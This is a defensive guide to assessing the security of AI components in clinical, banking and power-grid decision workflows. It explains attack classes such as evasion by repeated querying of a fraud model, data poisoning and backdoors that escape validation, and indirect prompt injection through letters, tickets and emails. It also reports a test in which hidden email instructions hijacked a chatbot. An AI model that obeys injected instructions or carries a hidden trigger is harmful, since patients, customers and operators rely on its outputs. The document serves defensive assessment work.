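# Security assessment of AI components in clinical, financial and infrastructure decisions

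## AI components in high-stakes decisions and what a security assessment asks

A security assessment of an AI component examines how an attacker could corrupt it, disable it or extract information from it, and what would then happen in the organisation that relies on it. Hospitals, banks and utilities use models in decision workflows, which are sequences of data, models, people and systems that end in a consequential action, such as a treatment, a payment or a switching operation on a power grid. An AI component is a model together with the data, prompts, tools and interfaces it needs to do its step in the workflow. The assessment covers all of these, because an attacker may find a document store or a data feed easier to reach than the model.

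Many steps can separate a model's output from an action. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, reports the results of the LungIMPACT trial, which took place between July 2023 and December 2024 in five NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England. Qure.ai's qXR software analysed chest X-rays requested by primary care practices and flagged abnormal ones for radiologists to read early. After a suspicious report, patients still needed a CT scan, a clinic appointment and follow-up before anyone could diagnose cancer. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, announced that radiologists had reported sooner but that the time from X-ray to diagnosis had not fallen significantly. Among 93,326 X-rays and 558 cancers, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with AI prioritisation and 46 days without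 it, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. The delays came later, in scans and appointments. NHS policy calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, a standard that hospitals struggle to meet. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*, the researchers advised against using AI to reorder the worklist in this setting.

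A similar flag had a larger effect at another hospital. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,252 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, at one academic medical centre before and after it installed an AI triage device. For patients who had an embolism, the average time from scan to first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes in working hours. At nights and weekends the reduction was under three minutes and not statistically significant, probably because scans arrived less often, so moving up the queue saved less time.

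Moving one patient up a queue makes others wait longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, a 2025 simulation study, treats this as a trade-off and argues that hospitals should count patients whose conditions the device was not built to detect, since they wait in the same queue. A false flag can therefore harm a patient whose own scan the model never analysed. How much an attacker could achieve by corrupting a flag depends on the department, the hour and the other patients waiting, none of which the classifier's accuracy figures measure.

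### Accuracy validation and security assessment

To validate a model, a team runs it on a sample of cases like those it will process in use and reports how often its outputs match the known answers. The embolism device had a reported sensitivity of 90.6% (the share of embolisms it flags) and a specificity of 89.9% (the share of embolism-free scans it leaves alone). About 15% of the scans in the study showed an embolism. At those rates, 1,000 scans would include 150 embolisms, of which the device would flag 136 and miss 14, and it would raise 86 false alarms. Which 14 patients it misses depends on things like anatomy and image quality. An attacker, however, deliberately chooses which cases to make the model get wrong, and testing on a validation sample doesn't measure how well the model resists this.

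Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance. In symbols, let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary cases, $f(x)$ the model's output for case $x$, $y(x)$ the right answer, and $A(x)$ the set of altered versions of $x$ that an attacker could submit without changing the right answer. Then

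$$\text{ordinary error} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[f(x) \neq y(x)\right]$$

$$\text{error under attack} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[f(x') \neq y(x) \text{ for at least one } x' \in A(x)\right]$$

A model can have an ordinary error of 1% and an error under attack of 100%, because the attacker needs only one version in each set $A(x)$ that the model gets wrong.

Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 payments at a bank are fraudulent. A fraud model that releases every payment is 99% accurate but catches no fraud, so validators measure accuracy on fraudulent payments separately. A better model might correctly classify 99% of legitimate payments and 99% of fraudulent ones. Validating it on a sample of 10,000 payments would put its overall accuracy at 99%, give or take about 0.2 percentage points.

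Now an attacker wants to get 20 fraudulent payments past the model. If they resembled the fraud in the sample, the bank could expect to miss 0.2 of them, so probably none. But the attacker has a copy of the model and can test variants of each payment with different amounts, timing and recipients. If each variant has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 1,000 variants passes is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or about 99.996%. With 1,000 variants of each payment, the chance of finding one that passes for all 20 is above 99.9%. The attacker submits only those variants, and the model misses all 20. Its accuracy falls from 99.00% to 98.98% over all 100,020 payments, a change too small for anyone monitoring that figure to notice.

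Real variants resemble one another, so the true number of tries could be much larger or much smaller. The order of magnitude is plausible, though, because Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of fooling a classifier through queries alone typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers don't need sophisticated methods either. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed 4,600 uncertain samples to human analysts. Among these, researchers found 100 that attackers had deliberately altered with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verified identities for US state benefit agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some of them with masks, deepfakes or photographs of other people. That figure counts attempts rather than successes, but people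 who claim benefits under a false name are not a random sample of applicants.

None of this makes total failure inevitable, because the size of $A(x)$ depends on what the attacker can alter, what they know about the model and how often they can try. A claim that a component is robust therefore has a definite meaning only after the assessor has written down a threat model, which lists the attackers considered and their goals, access, knowledge and resources.

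Validation can also miss an attack that happened before it began. A model may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. If no case in the validation sample contains the trigger, the tampered model can score as well as a clean one. Validation is still necessary because an inaccurate model does damage even without an attack.

### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

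Security engineers commonly divide what they protect into integrity, availability and confidentiality, and each has a meaning for a model.

A model has integrity when its outputs reflect genuine inputs and the purpose its owner deployed it for. Altering an X-ray image so that the classifier does not flag a tumour violates integrity, and so does corrupting the training data a year earlier. Availability means that the people and systems that depend on the model get its output in time to use it. An electricity forecast that arrives after operators have had to commit to a plan is an availability failure, even if it is accurate.

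Confidentiality means that nobody extracts information they have no right to: patient records in the training data, the model's parameters, or the documents it uses while running. Vassilev and colleagues group these harms under "privacy", the usual term in research on attacks against machine learning, where it covers a company's secrets as well as personal data.

A loss of integrity leads most directly to wrong actions, but the properties depend on each other. An attacker who reconstructs a model from its answers has broken confidentiality and now has something close to the practice copy in the fraud example. For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse as a separate goal, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

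### Attack classes in the NIST taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy divides AI into predictive systems, which classify or forecast, and generative systems. Its main classes of attack on predictive systems are these:

- In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output; NIST uses the term "adversarial example" for such an adversarial input.
- In a poisoning attack, someone interferes with training, either by corrupting the training data (data poisoning) or by changing the model itself, in order to degrade it generally, change its answers on a few chosen cases or plant a backdoor.
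- In a privacy attack, someone questions a deployed model to reconstruct training records, find out whether a particular person's record was among them, infer facts about the training data as a whole or copy the model.

Generative systems inherit most of these problems, and the taxonomy sets out further classes for them:

- In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with data, a model or another part that the organisation obtains from a third party.
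- In a direct prompting attack, the system's own user writes input that gets round its restrictions or draws out information it should withhold.
- In an indirect prompt injection attack, a third party plants instructions in a document or web page that the model will later read.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it may treat text from an untrusted source as a command. The consequences are greater when the model drives an agent, software that repeatedly prompts a model and uses its output to operate tools. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs which once went to a human reader now serve as intermediate steps towards planning, tool use and execution, so the harm may come from an action rather than from misleading text.

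The taxonomy is voluntary guidance that gives assessors a common vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not address how an organisation should decide whether to use a system given these attacks, and they recommend no acceptable level of risk. Those judgements require knowledge of the workflow.

### Three workflows

Three illustrative workflows recur in the sections that follow.

In the hospital, a classifier reorders the chest X-ray worklist so that radiologists read suspected abnormalities first. A language model drafts a summary from the patient record for the clinician who decides on treatment.

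In the bank, a fraud model scores each payment, and the payment system holds or releases the money based on the score. A credit model scores loan applicants, and an agent reads the documents they upload.

In the electricity utility, a model forecasts the load (the demand for power), and a restoration planner uses the forecast to work out how to reconnect customers after an outage. A language-model assistant advises the operators in the control room.

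The control-room assistant is the most speculative part of the three workflows. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) give fraud detection and power-demand forecasting as examples of AI use in the financial and energy sectors, and note that predictive models have a long history in critical infrastructure. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, though their sources mentioned possible future uses such as real-time control of energy infrastructure under human supervision. Their survey dates from October 2024 and relied on what agencies and published studies had reported.

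### The five questions of an assessment

An assessor asks the same five questions about each component.

1. Where does the model sit? The assessor records what feeds the component and who or what receives its output. The answer may not match the organisation's network diagram. *Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, a 2026 paper on hospital systems, argues that the security boundary should follow an interface's influence on the clinical workflow, whatever its network location and whoever owns it. By that standard a supplier's cloud service that reorders the X-ray worklist belongs inside the hospital's assessment.

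2. Who could influence it? *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the attackers whom hospitals face as the same ones as before, with a larger attack surface to work on, meaning more points at which they could influence a system or extract information from it. Some of those points lie far from the hospital: an attacker who slips a tampered model file into a public repository can reach a clinical system without touching the hospital's own computers. Motives can be mundane too. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) gives the example of a fraudulent insurance claim that passes because a model wrongly scores its risk as low.

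3. What would a corrupted output cause? The assessor follows the false output from step to step until it reaches an action or something stops it. A suppressed flag on an X-ray delays a reading, perhaps by minutes, perhaps by longer if the queue is full. A falsely low fraud score may release money within seconds, and the bank may never recover it.

4. What would stop it? The best answer is an independent check, a safeguard that does not rely on the data or model it is meant to check. A radiologist who reads every X-ray, flagged or not, can still find the tumour that the classifier missed. A clinician who reads only the drafted summary has no way to notice that it omits an allergy.

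5. What evidence supports the answers? The evidence should fit the component's role. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) argues that an agent for retrieving information or drafting text needs different validation from one that initiates actions or communicates directly with patients. Mathematical proof is rarely on offer: Vassilev and colleagues note that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs of the kind on which modern cryptography often relies, and that most defences have only experimental support. Assurance, the testing, review and monitoring that justify confidence in a component for a stated use, therefore rests largely on tests against particular attacks, and a new attack can overturn their results.

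## Mapping where models sit in a workflow

An assessor can only test components they know about, so the assessment begins by mapping every model between the original data and the final action.

Assessors usually map the workflow as a data-flow diagram, a notation that security engineers borrowed from software design. Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, list its four original elements: processes, which transform data; data stores, such as files and databases; external entities, which are people or software outside the organisation's control; and the data flows that connect them. Security engineers later added trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parties or systems that the organisation trusts to different degrees. In *MATRA* (2026), a method for assessing AI agents, the assessor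 draws the diagram from architecture documents, source code and deployment settings, then uses it to list the assets that need protection and how an attacker could reach them.

### The mapping procedure

1. Begin at the final action and work backwards. Take a payment leaving the bank. The payment system released it because its fraud score fell below a threshold. The fraud model computed that score from the payment details, the customer's device and the account history. The assessor keeps going until each line ends at a person, a measuring device or an outside organisation. Someone who starts from the organisation's list of AI projects will miss any model that nobody bought as AI.

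2. List every model on the way, including those inside vendors' products. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other government agencies. It recommends an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them. Each model needs its own entry. In Help Net Security's *AI isn’t one system, and your threat model shouldn’t be either*, Naor Penso, head of security at the chip company Cerebras, objects to a single category of "AI systems" because it puts a low-risk office tool beside a model in a critical workflow.

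3. Draw the data flows from source to action. *PriMod4AI* (2026), which describes a tool for assessing privacy threats, records each flow's source, destination, data type, sensitivity and purpose, and the stage of the model's life to which it belongs. The last field is easy to neglect. If a bank retrains a model once a year, a diagram of a normal working day will not include the training data.

4. Mark the trust boundaries. Some follow organisational lines, as when a letter from another hospital enters the patient record. Others run through a single model's input. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) works through an assistant that helps security analysts deal with alerts. It receives approved rules and analysts' commands, but also web pages, email headers and comments that users type into support tickets. If the model obeys an instruction planted in a ticket, it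 does so with its own legitimate access. In the bank, the same boundary separates the document agent's instructions from the payslip it is reading.

5. Record who can write to each input. This covers anyone who can change the value, with or without a login. A customer writes to the fraud model's input by making a payment, and a factory writes to the load forecaster's input by switching on its machines. Database administrators and data suppliers can usually write to far more.

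6. Record what the output can trigger, how fast, and whether anyone can undo it. An output advises if a person weighs it with other information, recommends if it proposes a specific action that a person must approve, and acts if a system carries it out without waiting for anyone. *Poisoned into Action* (2026) studies models that choose from a fixed list of actions. The surrounding software confirms that the chosen action is on the list, but not that it is right for the case. The assessor should therefore write down the whole list and assume that a corrupted output could trigger the most harmful item. Releasing a payment is always on the fraud model's list.

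7. Mark the data, suppliers and base models that several components share. A base model is a general model that one company trains and others adapt. An attacker who corrupts something shared can affect several components at once, and two components that agree because they read the same false record do not check each other.

A diagram's notation can affect what people remember to draw. Liebl and colleagues asked computer science students to look for threats to a wearable voice assistant that also monitors health. Of the students who used the standard elements, 42% drew the microphone, compared with 93% of those who also had symbols for physical parts and communication interfaces. The second group found about 50 relevant attack scenarios on average, against 27 for the first. Some of the difference may come from the drawing software, which offered the second group a ready-made list of parts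 that included a microphone. Still, a notation for mapping a power grid should include symbols for meters and circuit breakers, since false readings can enter at the meters and the breakers carry out the final action.

### The three workflows

The table applies the procedure to the hospital, the bank and the utility. All entries are illustrative, and a real organisation would have different inputs, staff and timings.

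| Component (illustrative) | Inputs | Who can write to them | Output | Next step | Authority | Time to act | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: X-ray classifier | X-ray images and their labels | Imaging staff, archive administrators, software vendor | Normal or abnormal flag | Worklist moves flagged X-rays up | Acts on the queue, advises on the diagnosis | Seconds to reorder; minutes to days until a reading | Staff can restore the order but not the lost time |
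| Hospital: record summariser | Clinical notes, medication and allergy lists, outside letters | Clinicians, clerks, other hospitals, patients who send messages | Draft summary | Clinician decides on treatment | Advises | Minutes to hours | Clinician can cancel a prescription but not a dose already given |
| Bank: fraud model | Payment details, device data, account history | Whoever controls the account, merchants, data suppliers | Risk score | Payment system holds or releases the money | Acts | Under a second | Staff can lift a hold; released money may be gone |
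| Bank: document agent | Uploaded payslips and statements, bank's instructions | Applicant, bank staff | Income and employment fields | Credit model reads the fields | Acts on the application record | Seconds | Staff can correct a field if they compare it with another source |
| Bank: credit model | Application, credit-bureau file, agent's fields | Applicant, credit bureau, other lenders, document agent | Credit score | Loan officer approves or declines | Recommends | Minutes to days | Easy before pay-out, hard afterwards |
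| Utility: load forecaster | Meter readings, weather forecasts, past demand | Customers, anyone who can alter meter data, weather supplier | Expected demand by area | Restoration planner loads the forecast | Advises | Minutes | Staff can rerun it until operators act |
| Utility: restoration planner | Load forecast, network model, equipment status | Forecaster, network engineers, substation sensors | Sequence of switching steps | Operator approves and sends commands | Recommends | Minutes | Operator can reopen a switch but not undo a second outage |
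| Utility: control-room assistant | Procedures, manuals, alarm logs, operator's questions | Engineers, equipment vendors, devices that generate logs | Written advice | Operator decides | Advises | Seconds to minutes | Operator can ignore it until acting on it |

The authority column covers only a component's own step, so it can make a component look harmless. The load forecaster only advises, but if the planner loads each new forecast automatically, nobody checks the forecast before it shapes a switching plan. The assessor has to trace a component's output to the first person who could reject the result, and note what that person can see.

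The bank's rows are also connected, because the credit model uses the document agent's output. An applicant who writes to the agent's input can therefore also influence the credit model's input. A team that mapped only the credit model would find that its income figure came from the bank's own database, and might treat the figure as internal data.

Items that several models share do not fit neatly into rows. The fraud model and the credit model might both use account history. The summariser, the document agent and the control-room assistant might all be adaptations of one company's base model. Someone who tampered with that base model could then reach a hospital, a bank and a utility, and none of the three would see the connection on its own map.

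### Working up from the assets

Once the map exists, an assessor can check whether a known attack would work on the system. Catalogues of attack techniques such as MITRE's ATLAS support this approach, which Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) call top-down in *Threat Modeling for AI*. They object that the assessor must go through the whole system again for each new attack, including parts that belong to other companies and that the assessor cannot inspect. They propose starting from the assets instead.

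The assessment covers eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details that accompany outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validation or monitoring, the results of validation or monitoring, and hyperparameters (the settings that govern a model's design and training). For each asset, the assessor records which of nine capabilities an attacker could have. Four involve altering the asset: changing it at will, changing it within limits, influencing it indirectly, or *contributing* to it, which means adding data without being able to read the rest. Another four are grades of read access, from seeing the whole asset to observing only how often a system uses it. The ninth is withholding the asset from those who need it.

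Control over a part usually gives weaker control over the whole. The loan applicant has full control over a payslip because they can write anything in it. They can only contribute to the agent's complete prompt, which also holds the bank's instructions. They can influence the agent's output, and therefore the input to the credit model, which receives that output. The assessor can follow such links between outputs and inputs to work out what an attacker at one end of a workflow could do at the other.

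Let $F$ be the attacker's footprint, the set of pairs $(a, c)$ in which the attacker could gain capability $c$ over asset $a$. Let $R_t$ be the set of pairs $(a, r)$ that attack $t$ requires. The attack is in scope if

$$\text{for every } (a, r) \in R_t \text{ there is some } (a, c) \in F \text{ with } c \succeq r,$$

where $c \succeq r$ means that capability $c$ is at least as strong as $r$ or implies it.

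In the Intel method, for example, a backdoor attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to later inputs so that they contain the trigger. If the bank retrains its fraud model on past payments, any customer can do both by making payments and choosing the details of later ones. This access puts the attack in scope, even if the customer has never broken into the bank's computers. It would take an experiment to find out whether a few planted payments would change a model trained on millions.

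When a new attack appears, the assessor lists its requirements and compares them with the footprints on file. This works only if each attacker has a separate footprint. Otherwise, the assessor could combine a database administrator's access with an outsider's and report an attack that neither could carry out alone.

The assessor records third-party parts in the same footprint, as written assumptions about what an attacker might have done to each part before it arrived, and gives a reason for each assumption. For the hospital's classifier, the assessor might write that outsiders could have contributed to the training images, because the vendor collects them from many clinics and has not explained how it screens them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept records of where the part came from, the producer's reputation, or years of study by outside researchers as grounds for assuming that an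 attacker could have done less. Two teams that use the same base model for different purposes can share an assumption about it, because the assumption concerns how the producer made the model, provided that someone checks whether the reasons still hold.

A model's good reputation is weak evidence that it hasn't been tampered with, since a model with a backdoor can still become popular. The method replaces unspoken trust with a statement that others can dispute, but the statement may still be wrong.

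Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues demonstrate the method on two examples, a system that answers questions from company documents and an agent that writes and compiles code. The examples show that the method can be applied, but not whether it works better than the alternatives, because they do not include a comparison with another method or a count of the vulnerabilities found and missed. ThreatFinderAI, an earlier asset-based tool, had a stricter trial. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), participants used it to recreate a threat model that security experts had drawn up for an AI healthcare platform. The participants' results could be checked against the experts' model, but the trial could not reveal anything the experts had overlooked.

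### A boundary that follows influence on care

In 2021 an incident at a cloud service of Elekta, a radiotherapy supplier, interrupted cancer treatment at several healthcare organisations, although nobody had directly compromised the machines that deliver the radiation. A hospital that mapped only its own network would have left out the cloud service.

*Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions*, the October 2026 paper that sets the security boundary by influence on care, cites this case. Its framework groups technologies into "clinical micro-networks", each made up of the devices, applications and services that support one clinical function. The group for giving medication may include the medication system, the patient identification service, the electronic record and the interfaces that supply allergy information.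 The assessor draws the boundary by asking whether each interface could change clinical data, issue a command, alter a configuration or interrupt information that staff need. The hospital's record summariser therefore belongs inside the medication boundary if prescribers rely on its account of a patient's allergies.

The paper evaluates the framework by simulation. The simulated environment has 100 artificial technologies in five micro-networks, and in each of 100 runs an attack starts at random points and spreads along the links. One measure, cyber exposure, adds up the compromised technologies, weighted by their criticality and privileges. The other is a clinical-impact index:

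$$I = \sum_i D_i \, r_i \, d_i \, f_i \, k_i$$

Here $D_i$ is 1 if the attack disrupts the clinical function of technology $i$ and 0 otherwise, $r_i$ is its clinical relevance, $d_i$ is how much a clinical protocol depends on it, $f_i$ is its potential to affect patients directly and $k_i$ is its criticality.

When the researchers raised $d$ from 0.2 to 1.0, the index rose from 1.021 to 7.567 while cyber exposure stayed at 25.526. The model guarantees this result, which the paper presents as evidence that technical exposure and clinical consequences can diverge. Exposure does not depend on $d$, but every term in the index is multiplied by $d$, so the change makes each term five times as large. The number of disrupted technologies also rose by about half, from 18.48 to 28.36, because the model makes disruption more likely when dependency is high. These two effects account for nearly all of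 the increase in the index.

Another experiment added 35 one-way links of the kind that a new cloud connection might create. Exposure rose by about 4% and the clinical index by about 7%. In a two-way version, the increases were about 50% and 45%. But that version had 396 links, and making only the 35 new links two-way would have given 237, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of making the new connection two-way.

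The paper acknowledges that its parameters do not come from any real hospital and that it leaves out staff, backup procedures and recovery. The main support for the framework therefore comes from incidents like Elekta's, where harm spread from one organisation to another through a clinical dependency.

### Network levels and the load forecast

Utilities already have a standard map of their networks. The Purdue Model sorts equipment into levels according to its distance from the physical process. CISA's guidance adds examples of AI at each level:

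- Level 0 contains sensors and actuators, the devices that measure or move something. They supply data for training models.
- Level 1 contains local controllers, some of which now run small models that detect anomalies or balance loads.
- Level 2 contains the supervisory systems and screens for a single process, where a model may warn operators of early signs of a fault.
- Level 3 supervises a whole site and stores its past measurements. Models here predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators.
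- Levels 4 and 5 are the enterprise and business networks, where organisations typically use language models and agents, sometimes on data exported from the lower levels.

The levels help a utility decide where to separate networks, but an office system can matter as much as a controller. The load forecaster, for example, might run on an office network at level 4 because it needs outside weather data and staff may also use its results to buy power. The restoration planner at level 3 loads the forecast, an operator at level 2 approves the plan, controllers at level 1 carry out the commands, and breakers at level 0 reconnect a district. If the forecast for that district is far too low, the plan may connect more demand than the lines can carry. An attacker who tampers with the forecast could therefore influence the breakers without logging in to operational technology.

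CISA recommends pushing data from the operational network to AI systems, preferably through one-way transfers, so that those systems have no permanent route back in. This protects the readings sent to the forecaster, but the finished forecast still has to return. A firewall can check that the file came from the right server in the right format, but not whether a forecast of 40 megawatts for the district should have been 80. On the map, the returning forecast should have its own arrow and trust boundary, and the forecaster should have the same importance rating as the switching decision it feeds, regardless of its server's level.

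The guidance also separates passive AI, whose recommendations can go through an existing approval process, from active AI, which directly influences control and can make a problem worse before operators notice. A component can move between these groups when someone changes the software around it. If the utility let the planner send commands without approval, the forecast would feed active control even though the forecasting model itself hadn't changed.

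### What maps miss

A map drawn from documents shows only the systems the organisation knows it has. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at all but one organisation described staff using AI tools without approval, and the exception had blocked such tools early. One interviewee estimated that 80 to 90% of people used them. Some organisations found that informal use continued after they had provided an approved tool.

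Most of this use was ordinary office work, such as drafting reports, summarising spreadsheets and looking up regulations. Interviewees reported no unsanctioned agents and no use in safety-critical functions. However, most were senior staff describing what they could see, and one said that colleagues built their own document-search systems and hid them until they wanted to share them. The study did not cover hospitals or banks.

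Monitoring can find some of these tools. One organisation's data-loss software raised over 1,300 alerts in a month, and another's logs showed large numbers of documents going into ChatGPT. Neither method helps much when an employee photographs a screen with a personal phone. Several interviewees preferred watching and talking to staff over blocking tools, because a ban could push staff onto devices the organisation cannot see. An assessor can also sit with the people who do the work and ask them to go through a recent case, including anything they looked up or pasted in.

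Copied text is hard to trace because the record of its origin isn't copied with it. If a clinician pastes a model-drafted summary into the patient record, the model will treat it as a clinician's note when writing the next summary, and the omission of an allergy may appear to be the clinician's. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard of staff writing training materials with informal AI tools. If a utility later adds those materials to the retrieval store that its control-room assistant searches for answers, the map will show them as a trusted internal source, even though an outside model partly wrote them.

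Vendors can make a map out of date without telling anyone. Interviewees described suppliers switching on AI features in products the organisation had already approved, which left security teams to catch up. CISA advises operators to negotiate contracts that require explicit details of AI features, including the conditions under which the operator can turn them off. Such a contract helps with future changes, but for products already in place, the assessor has to compare the current settings with the approved ones.

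Diagrams of a single decision also tend to leave out how decisions feed back into the training data. In the fraud example, the model missed 20 payments. If the bank retrains before the account holders report them, the training data will label them as legitimate, and the next version may accept more like them. The same loop runs more slowly in lending. The bank learns whether approved applicants repay but never learns what the declined ones would have done, so each model helps determine which cases train the next one. The map should have an arrow from the outcome back to the training data, with a note of who can affect the label and how long the bank waits before using it.

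## Identifying attackers, their access and their goals

A workflow map records who can write to each input, and a threat model adds what those people want and what limits them. The assessor should record each attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources, and how much risk of detection the attacker will accept. The goal should be an outcome of the workflow, such as an approved loan, because a borrower gains from a wrong credit score only if the bank lends on it.

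The table does this for the bank's credit model. All entries are illustrative.

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Resources | Tolerance for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower | One approved loan | A few form fields and uploaded documents | Online advice, reasons for an earlier refusal | A few applications | Low: applies under their own name |
| Model supplier | Hide a defect or favour certain applicants | Parameters, training data, updates | Everything about the model, less about the bank's checks | Skilled staff, months of time | Low: discovery could end the business |
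| Insider who labels past loans | Help an accomplice or take revenge | "Repaid" and "defaulted" labels in the training data | Labelling rules and how often anyone reviews the labels | Daily access, little money | Low: risks dismissal and prosecution |
| Criminal group | Many loans that nobody will repay | Stolen identities, bought accounts | Learns from which applications pass | Money, tools, hundreds of identities | High: can afford to lose most of the identities |
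| State | Customers' financial data, or a way to disrupt lending later | Stolen staff logins, a compromised supplier | Possibly a full copy of the model | Specialist teams, years of time | Low while spying, higher during sabotage |

An attacker's tolerance for detection is easy to overlook, but it can matter more than skill. Suppose each falsified application has an independent 1% chance of approval. A borrower who risks only three attempts has about a 3% chance of getting a loan. A criminal group willing to have hundreds of applications rejected can submit 500 under stolen names, which would yield five loans on average and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

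The supplier's row may need to be split. A company that ships a model under its own name risks its reputation if a customer discovers tampering, but an intruder inside that company has the same access and little to lose.

An insider whose job is to label loans passes every permission check. Beyer (2026) describes *TRACE*, a threat-modelling method that the security firm Oak Security developed through its work on blockchain systems. It distinguishes authorisation (whether a system permits an action) from authority (what someone could cause by using their permissions). Beyer argues that common methods check authorisation and neglect authority, so they overlook administrators, suppliers and others who can do harm without exceeding their permissions.

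Beyer also objects that these methods consider each attacker separately. Keeping a separate footprint for each attacker stops an assessor from inventing an impossible attacker, but a borrower could pay the insider to relabel past loans that resemble their own. If the assessor finds this plausible, the pair should have its own row, with the reason beside it. TRACE comes from consulting practice, and Beyer lists its empirical validation as an open question.

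### Three methods applied to the record summariser

An assessor who fills in such a table from experience may forget an attacker or an effect. STRIDE-AI, MITRE ATLAS and STPA-Sec each help the assessor find what is missing, but they start from different points. Applying them to the hospital's record summariser, which reads outside letters, patients' messages and the hospital's own notes, shows how they differ.

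STRIDE is a list of six threat categories that Microsoft introduced for ordinary software. The assessor considers each category at every trust boundary on the data-flow diagram. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts the categories to models. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| STRIDE category | STRIDE-AI version | Example for the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service poses as the summariser and collects the notes staff give it |
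| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Corrupted training examples teach the model to leave out one class of drug |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | No log connects a false line in a summary with the note it came from |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated questions draw out details of patients in the training data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Very long letters slow the model until summaries arrive after the appointment |
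| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | An instruction in a patient's message makes the model break its rules |

The grid prompts the assessor to consider problems that do not look like attacks on treatment. For example, without a log of sources, the hospital could discover a false summary but be unable to find out who caused it.

The adapted STRIDE-AI categories are narrower than the original STRIDE ones. Spoofing originally covered any false identity, such as someone writing to the hospital in another hospital's name, but the STRIDE-AI version covers only a fake model. A letter that falsely reports "no known allergies" does not clearly fit any of the adapted categories either. It contains no instruction, so it does not bypass the model's rules, and it can cause harm without entering the training data. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in healthcare language models, describes attackers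 who insert fabricated records into the feeds between hospital systems to distort later training. The summariser could read those records the same day, long before anyone retrained a model on them. An assessor should therefore go through both the original and the adapted categories.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method, STRIDE-AI, on a test chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. Using the method, they identified instructions hidden in emails as a likely threat. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attempts succeeded. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put labels around the email text, 15% succeeded. The drop measures how well those defences worked against these prompts, but it doesn't show whether STRIDE-AI finds more threats than an experienced tester would without it.

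MITRE ATLAS starts from attackers' behaviour. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders have used against computer systems, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI. The version of ATLAS that *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* uses contains 167 techniques, grouped under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate aims. For the summariser, an assessor could use the two catalogues to trace a path in which someone emails a malicious attachment to a clerk, logs in with the clerk's account and edits a patient's notes. STRIDE-AI highlights the false note at the last boundary, and ATLAS adds the earlier steps, each of which gives the hospital a chance to detect the attack.

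Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out that ATLAS does not include a procedure for carrying out an assessment. Beyer similarly criticizes ATT&CK for describing how known adversaries operate but not what a particular system must protect. An assessor could match every step of the attack on the clerk and still not learn that the allergy list matters more than the patient's address.

STPA-Sec, a security version of a method for analysing accidents, starts from harm. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, set out its five steps, which could go like this for the summariser:

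1. Identify unacceptable losses. A patient has a severe allergic reaction.
2. Identify the hazards that could lead to them. A clinician prescribes without knowing about the allergy.
3. Identify the control actions. The clinician can start, withhold or stop a drug.
4. Work out when each action would be unsafe. Starting penicillin is unsafe if the summary omits a penicillin allergy or describes another patient. Withholding it may be unsafe if the summary invents an allergy.
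5. Set constraints that prevent the loss. The prescribing software must check each drug against the original allergy list, whatever the summary contains.

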